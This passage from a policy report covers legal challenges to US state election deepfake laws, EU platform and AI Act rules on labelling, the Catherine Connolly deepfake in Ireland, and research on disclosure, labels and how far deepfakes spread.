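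Park's conclusion on rebuttal is the easiest to challenge. She acknowledges in her order that a judge deciding a case without a trial is not supposed to weigh conflicting evidence, yet she chose between the experts. Her points about existing law and education are stronger because they rest largely on what the state and its expert said.

She also found the act far too broad. It covered anything made with "digital technology", which it did not define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message seen by one person. She held that the act was unconstitutionally vague as well, because speakers had to guess whether a post created a risk of changing votes, and officials could decide that according to their own biases.

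In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert (2026) called the ruling an important victory for satirists over an overly broad law. In July, MultiState still listed the act as blocked. It is unclear whether Hawaii appealed.

### Montana and New Mexico

Montana's SB 25, passed in 2025, required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Unlike Hawaii's act, it exempted satire. The law applied in the 60 days before voting to anyone who knew, or should have known, that an election communication was a deepfake. A first violation could cost a candidate or party up to $10,000, and repeat offenders could go to jail.

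In spring 2026 a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent voters flyers with altered photographs of state legislators. The committee's treasurer is Dan Bartel, a Republican former legislator. Some flyers showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. Another criticized a candidate's support for a bill to raise fuel taxes by showing the candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by the committee's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

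Three candidates filed complaints with Montana's commissioner of political practices, Chris Gallus. One of them, Republican state representative Jennifer Carlson, said the committee had made the image of her with a pride flag to injure her reputation or deceive voters. In late April, Gallus wrote to the committee that he was investigating and set a deadline for its response. Bartel and the committee sued in federal court on 6 May.

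On 20 August, the day before the hearing on a preliminary injunction, Gallus moved to drop the complaints. *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that he had concluded the flyers were "humorous or outlandish" enough to count as satire. In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, the committee's lawyers said they suspected the state was trying to avoid a ruling.

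Gallus's promise to dismiss the complaints did not end the case, and Judge Susan Watters ruled on 16 September. She found that the plaintiffs had good reason to fear enforcement, given the complaints and Gallus's response to them (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*).

She then found that the law was probably unconstitutional because it was content-based and viewpoint-based and was not narrowly tailored. The law's definition of a deepfake covered media made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party, so it could exclude an equally false but flattering image.

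The Montana case shows the limits of a satire exemption. The flyers qualified for it, but only after a four-month investigation of the committee that ran through the primary election. A candidate who dislikes an ad can start such an investigation by filing a complaint. A clearer exemption, or a quick way to dismiss weak complaints, might reduce this burden but would not fix the viewpoint discrimination that Watters found.

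Her injunction protects only Bartel and his committee. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who have not sued. That decision came two months before Mendez issued his final injunction in California and may explain why he too protected only the plaintiffs.

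New Mexico's law was challenged in August 2026. It requires a disclaimer on deceptive media in the 90 days before an election and carries civil penalties of up to $1,000 a violation, capped at $20,000. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

### Which laws remain enforceable

No court appears to have upheld an election deepfake law on the merits against a free-speech challenge. But most of the laws are still in force because nobody has won a court order blocking them.

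Minnesota can still enforce its ban against anyone, and New Mexico's law also appears to remain in force. Montana can enforce its law against everyone except Bartel and his committee, at least while their case continues. California can enforce the amended AB 2839, except perhaps against the three plaintiffs who won the 2025 injunction.

Hawaii's law is the most thoroughly blocked, because Park's order bars the officials it names from enforcing the law against anyone. As in California, the order does not name the private parties who may also sue under the law, which in Hawaii are candidates and voter groups.

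### Whether campaigns disclose their use of AI

Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington tried to measure how much AI content campaigns produce and whether they disclose it. Their study, published in November 2026, covers 12,977 candidates for federal, state and mayoral offices between 2023 and 2025. They ran AI detectors on text and images from campaign websites and X accounts, and on text from campaign emails.

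The detectors flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images. AI use rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures. Incumbents' campaigns used about 20% less AI than challengers' campaigns.

The researchers found only one campaign website that said it contained AI-generated content. They also checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with images the detector had flagged, and found no AI notice from the candidate or the platform on any of them.

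The result for images is weaker than it looks because the detector makes mistakes. The researchers tested it on 340 images that an earlier study had labelled, half of them as AI-made. It wrongly flagged 5.2% of the total, or about one in ten of the images labelled as not AI-made. It flagged only 6.1% of all images in the campaign data, so its error rate there must have been lower, but many of the flagged images could still be ordinary photographs that needed no notice. The detector also missed about a third of the AI-made images in the test, so the study could have overlooked much AI content.

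Campaign spending records were of little help. The researchers found 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, mostly for voter outreach and logistics, but only four had paid for tools that could generate images or graphics. Campaigns can also use free tools or hire consultants who use AI without disclosing it.

The researchers also tested whether state laws reduce the use of AI by comparing candidates in the same state before and after a law took effect, adjusting for changes elsewhere in the same year. They found no overall difference. Federal candidates used slightly less AI under a state law, but state and municipal candidates did not. The researchers warn that even the federal result does not show that the laws caused the change.

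This is weak evidence of whether the laws work as intended. Most of them target deceptive fakes, while the study counted every kind of detectable AI content, including routine campaign text. A law could stop every deceptive fake in a state and barely change the total. The study also left out video, the format of the Harris parody and many other well-known deepfakes.

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos from the midterm campaigns that were made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, Fortune reported that month. These figures are better evidence about the midterms than the University of Washington study, whose data end in 2025.

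But an ad without a disclaimer does not necessarily break the law. Nineteen states had no election deepfake law in July, by MultiState's count, and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that federal law does not yet regulate these ads. Even in a state with a law, the video may have appeared too long before the election or been too obviously fake to be covered. In Texas, an unlabelled deepfake of a rival could be a crime in mid-October but legal in mid-September. An AI-generated shot of an empty factory would probably need no disclaimer in most states, because it does not show a real person doing something they did not do.

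Neither count sorts the unlabelled material in this way, so the share that broke a law is unknown. Gueorguieva and colleagues chose not to assess legal compliance because they would have had to decide which content was deceptive. They describe the lack of disclosure as only an early sign of possible violations.

Records of penalties are also scarce. In the best-documented attempt to enforce one of these laws, Montana's commissioner concluded that the flyers were legal satire, and the committee paid no fine. It is unclear whether any other state has fined or convicted anyone under its election deepfake law. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that so few cases have reached court that there is no precedent on which uses of AI the laws cover. They add that state election boards often lack the technical skill to find undisclosed AI content. Colorado has tried to make detection easier by requiring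 deepfakes to carry metadata that identifies the tool used and the time of creation, but a campaign that omits the visible disclaimer may well omit the metadata too.

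## The EU's election guidelines for large platforms, and the evidence on labels

Most American laws on election deepfakes apply to the people who make or post them, while the European Union relies more on the largest platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires those platforms to reduce the overall risk to elections and lets them choose most of the methods. The nearest American counterpart, California's AB 2655, required platforms to deal with particular fakes.

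### What the DSA requires

The DSA's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X and LinkedIn. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them.

Article 34 of the act requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including harm to "civic discourse and electoral processes". They have to examine their recommendation algorithms, moderation, terms of service, advertising systems and use of data (Sekwenz and Gsenger, 2025, *Mapping Compliance*). Under Article 35 they must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. Independent auditors check their work, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

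To find that a platform broke these rules, the Commission would have to show that the platform's safeguards were inadequate, not merely that one deepfake got through. Platforms must also handle reports of illegal content, but other EU and national laws determine what is illegal, and a deceptive video of a candidate may be lawful.

### The 2024 election guidelines

The European Commission published its guidance on elections in March 2024, before the European Parliament elections that June, and formally adopted it in April. *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) also covers national elections, as well as regional votes and referendums where a platform identifies a risk in its assessment.

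The guidelines are not binding. But a platform that departs from them must prove to the Commission that its own measures are equally effective, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs*. Following them is therefore safer for a company that wants to avoid an investigation.

The Commission recommends that platforms set up a team that knows the country and its languages, direct users to official information on how to vote, work with fact-checkers and stop disinformation from earning advertising money. These measures should be in place one to six months before the electoral period and stay for at least a month afterwards.

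During the campaign, each platform should have a tested emergency plan that involves its senior managers. After the vote, it should review how quickly it responded to reports and how many people saw the content it acted on. The Commission recommends publishing a version of this review.

The guidelines' advice on generative AI depends on what the service does. A company whose tools can create deceptive content should add watermarks or other marks that software can detect, test the tools for election misuse before release, and block prompts that break its rules. A platform that spreads such content should label deepfakes clearly and keep the label in place when users share the post. It should also limit how far its recommendation system spreads deceptive AI content, and test whether its labels work.

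Much of this applies only where "technically feasible". Under the guidelines, platforms should also consider the effect on political expression, parody and satire before they restrict lawful AI content.

### The binding rules on labels and political ads

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required labels on some deepfakes. The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that used an AI system to make the deepfake. According to the European Commission's guidance (2026), the duty covers only professional use, which should normally include use by a political campaign. The deployer must label the deepfake even if they did not intend to deceive anyone. The act's definition of a deepfake also covers realistic fakes of places and events, and of people who do not exist but plausibly could.

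Article 50 separately requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

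Satirists must still disclose deepfakes, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work, according to Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations*. This rule is less strict than the satire disclaimer in California's original AB 2839. To qualify, the work must be "evidently" satirical, which the Commission interprets strictly, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. A realistic parody that some viewers might believe could therefore need the ordinary label.

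The EU also regulates political advertising under a 2024 regulation that has mostly applied since October 2025. Political ads must carry a label and disclose who paid for them, how much they cost and whether they targeted particular groups. The regulation does not ban deepfakes.

Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, responded by ending political ad sales in the EU, saying the rules were too difficult to apply. TikTok already prohibited political ads, although Sekwenz and Gsenger note that it failed a test of that ban in 2024. As a result, the new labels apply to far fewer ads, and campaigns can still reach voters through ordinary posts. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, EDMO Ireland, part of an EU-funded network that monitors disinformation, found that some public archives of political ads had disappeared and others were incomplete.

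### The Connolly deepfake

Ireland voted for a president on Friday 24 October 2025. Earlier that week, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake news bulletin in the style of RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, an AI version of a well-known newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn. A fake Connolly then confirmed it "with great regret", and a fake correspondent said that the election was cancelled and that her rival Heather Humphreys would win automatically.

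The video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Meta removed the account on the Wednesday for breaking its rule against impersonation. The Irish Times reports that Meta acted after a call from the Irish Independent, while the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* attributes the removal to a warning from Ireland's Electoral Commission. Both the call and the warning may have contributed.

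Art O'Leary, the head of the Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online", RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* reports. If he meant the original Facebook post, the commission knew about it for most of the 12 hours.

The fake also drew tens of thousands of views on X, and similar videos were still on YouTube on Wednesday morning, according to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*. Briefly's *Catherine Connolly files complaint to Electoral Commission over viral AI deepfake videos*, which summarizes the Irish Independent's reporting, says the whole series of fake bulletins had more than 160,000 views on Facebook.

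Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, asked Meta what it had done and reminded it of its election duties under the DSA. The regulator's chairman, Jeremy Godfrey, told the committee that the regulator's role was to judge whether the platforms had acted appropriately, not to ask for the video's removal, and that it would send its evaluation to the European Commission, which enforces these duties. The Commission said at the time that it was in touch with the Irish authorities, according to The National's *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race* (2025). It is unclear whether the Commission took the matter further.

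Connolly also complained to the Electoral Commission. Jane Bourke, a lawyer quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake ‘highlights gap in law’* (2025), said it was "a challenge" to take meaningful action over such videos under Irish law. Connolly won with about 63% of first-preference votes, so the fake almost certainly did not decide the election, but a similar video could matter more in a close race.

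Article 50 was not yet in force, and its labelling duty would probably have made little difference. Someone trying to convince voters that an election has been cancelled has no reason to label the video, and an anonymous hoaxer is hard to fine. The machine-readable marks are more promising because the AI company adds them, not the hoaxer. Meta could have detected such a mark as soon as someone uploaded the video, if the AI company had added one and the hoaxer had not removed it.

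### How platforms handled other reports

*Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) provides the best evidence on how platforms responded to reports in the same election. O'Brien and Culloty work for EDMO Ireland, which flagged 177 posts and accounts to LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and YouTube through a rapid response system. The platforms had agreed to review the reports but did not have to act on them. X had left the EU's disinformation code in 2023 and did not take part.

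The platforms acted on 87 of the 177 items. They removed or blocked all 49 illegal election-day posts, which were mainly photographs of ballots, but acted on only 38 of the other 128 items, or 30%. This suggests that platforms respond much more reliably to a clear legal ban than to their own broader rules on elections.

The platforms acted on 13 of the 26 items involving AI. YouTube acted on eight of its nine, mostly by adding a label, and TikTok on five of its ten. Meta acted on none of its five, and LinkedIn on neither of its two. Meta's removal of the Connolly account does not seem to be included in this count, since the most urgent reports went through other channels.

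O'Brien and Culloty also found the decisions inconsistent. TikTok removed some AI videos from one account but left up three others that the researchers considered just as clearly fake. YouTube's labels were often hard to see, and they disappear when someone downloads a video to post it elsewhere.

These figures do not measure how often platforms break the DSA, because the monitors chose which posts to flag, saw only part of what was online, and may sometimes have been wrong about the rules.

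### The Commission's election cases

The Commission has opened three formal DSA cases that deal partly with elections. It began investigating X in December 2023 and Meta in April 2024. In December 2024 it opened a case against TikTok after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election over suspected interference. That case concerns TikTok's recommendation system and its handling of political ads rather than deepfakes.

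In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The decision covered X's paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, but not whether X had done enough to protect elections. By the end of 2025 the Commission had not ruled on the election-risk part of any of the three cases, and it is unclear whether it has done so since.

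### The free-speech dispute

Critics fear that platforms will remove lawful posts to be safe, because a company risks a large fine for doing too little about disinformation, while a user whose post is removed can usually only appeal. Terms such as "disinformation" are also vague, and Sekwenz and Gsenger observe that without clear definitions, platforms will struggle to build systems that detect it automatically.

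The Irish results show little sign of this caution. The platforms took no action on 72 of the 85 posts that EDMO Ireland reported as election disinformation, and YouTube rejected all 13 reports it received. But the monitors were looking for harmful posts that platforms had missed, so their study could not show how many lawful posts platforms had wrongly removed.

Another objection is that officials can get speech taken down without ordering it. Meta removed the Connolly account after a public body had reportedly raised concerns, and the Commission, which can fine platforms, helps run the system through which EU-funded monitors flag posts to them. To reduce this pressure, the guidelines say that contacts between national authorities and platforms should be limited to sharing information, and they recommend that both sides report on those contacts publicly. The objection is stronger for opinions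 or disputed claims than in the Connolly case, because few people would defend telling voters that an election is cancelled.

American officials have gone further and accused the EU of censorship. In a July 2025 report, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee called the DSA a "foreign censorship threat" and argued that global platforms would apply European standards to Americans. Vice President JD Vance and other members of the Trump administration made similar accusations over the fine against X.

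The Commission replies that the DSA does not require platforms to remove lawful speech and that it protects users by letting them challenge removals. O'Brien and Culloty likewise argue that the act targets the way platforms amplify harmful content, not individual posts. These arguments rebut the claim that Brussels decides what people may post, but they only partly resolve the concern about incentives, because platforms reduce "systemic risk" partly by removing, labelling or demoting individual posts.

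European courts would also approach the dispute differently, asking whether a restriction is proportionate rather than applying strict scrutiny. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that have a clear basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar test. In judging proportionality, courts consider both the severity of the penalty and the importance of fair elections.

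Political speech still gets strong protection. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that Ukraine had violated a lawyer's freedom of expression by giving him a suspended five-year prison sentence for handing out a few copies of a forged newspaper shortly before a presidential election. The newspaper falsely reported that the president had died. The court did not rule that a state may never punish false election news. A duty to label a deepfake is a much milder restriction than a prison sentence, so it would be easier to defend.

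### What labels do to viewers

Experiments suggest that labels make people more sceptical of both true and false content. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI images. Every label tested reduced belief in the posts' claims. Labels that said only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. Article 50 requires this kind of label, which explains how content was made, not whether it is misleading.

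Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, they report that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". The result suggests that a general AI label also makes people doubt accurate content, though video may work differently.

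Labels can also hurt the candidate who uses them. Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University (2024) showed about 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with the disclaimers that Michigan or Florida requires. The disclaimers lowered viewers' opinions of the candidate who ran the ad, especially when the ad attacked an opponent. This gives campaigns a reason to avoid disclosure and may help explain why so few American campaigns label their AI content.

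A deepfake may also keep much of its influence despite a label. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky describe three experiments with 175 to 275 people each. Participants watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A warning reduced the video's influence on their judgments, but even people who believed the warning often still relied on what they had seen. This supports the California expert's claim that deepfakes are "sticky", although none of the videos came from an election campaign.

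Specialists disagree about which measures should come first. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed 54 experts for *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*. The experts rated regulation 5.24 out of 7 for effectiveness, watermarking 5.20 and platform enforcement 4.91, but the sample was too small to show whether these scores really differed. When the experts had to choose, 30% named regulation as the most effective measure and 15% named it as the least effective. Of the experts contacted directly, only 12% took part, and the survey recorded their opinions, not the results of any policy.

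### How far election deepfakes spread

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, measured how many AI images circulated around a national vote. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, and ran the images through a detector they had built. It flagged 5.9% of the images. The researchers call all the flagged images deepfakes, although many were memes, artwork or edited logos that would not fit the usual definition.

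Flagged images received only 0.5% of all views on X, and politically harmful ones received only 0.1%. Accounts that posted many of them usually had small followings. About half of the flagged images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics.

Realistic fabrications, such as images that looked like news photographs, were less common but drew more views than most other political fakes. The researchers conclude that the main danger is a small number of convincing fakes rather than a large number of fakes overall. The Connolly bulletin fits this description. Its 30,000 views on Facebook were equivalent to less than 1% of Ireland's roughly 3.6 million registered voters, but it drew them within hours, just before the vote.

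Right-leaning accounts posted AI images more often than left-leaning ones. On X, the detector flagged 9.7% of images from right-leaning accounts and 6.5% of those from left-leaning accounts. Even an impartial labelling rule would therefore affect right-leaning accounts more, which could strengthen accusations of political bias.

In a test on 1,220 images from the same platforms, the detector correctly identified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. If it performed equally well across the whole study, about one in eight of the images it flagged as fake was real, but it missed more fakes than it wrongly flagged real images. The true share of AI images would then be between 6% and 7%.

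A bigger limitation is that the study left out video and audio, as well as Facebook, TikTok and private messages. Its low figures for reach therefore apply only to still images on three platforms, and would not have included the Connolly video or the Biden robocall.
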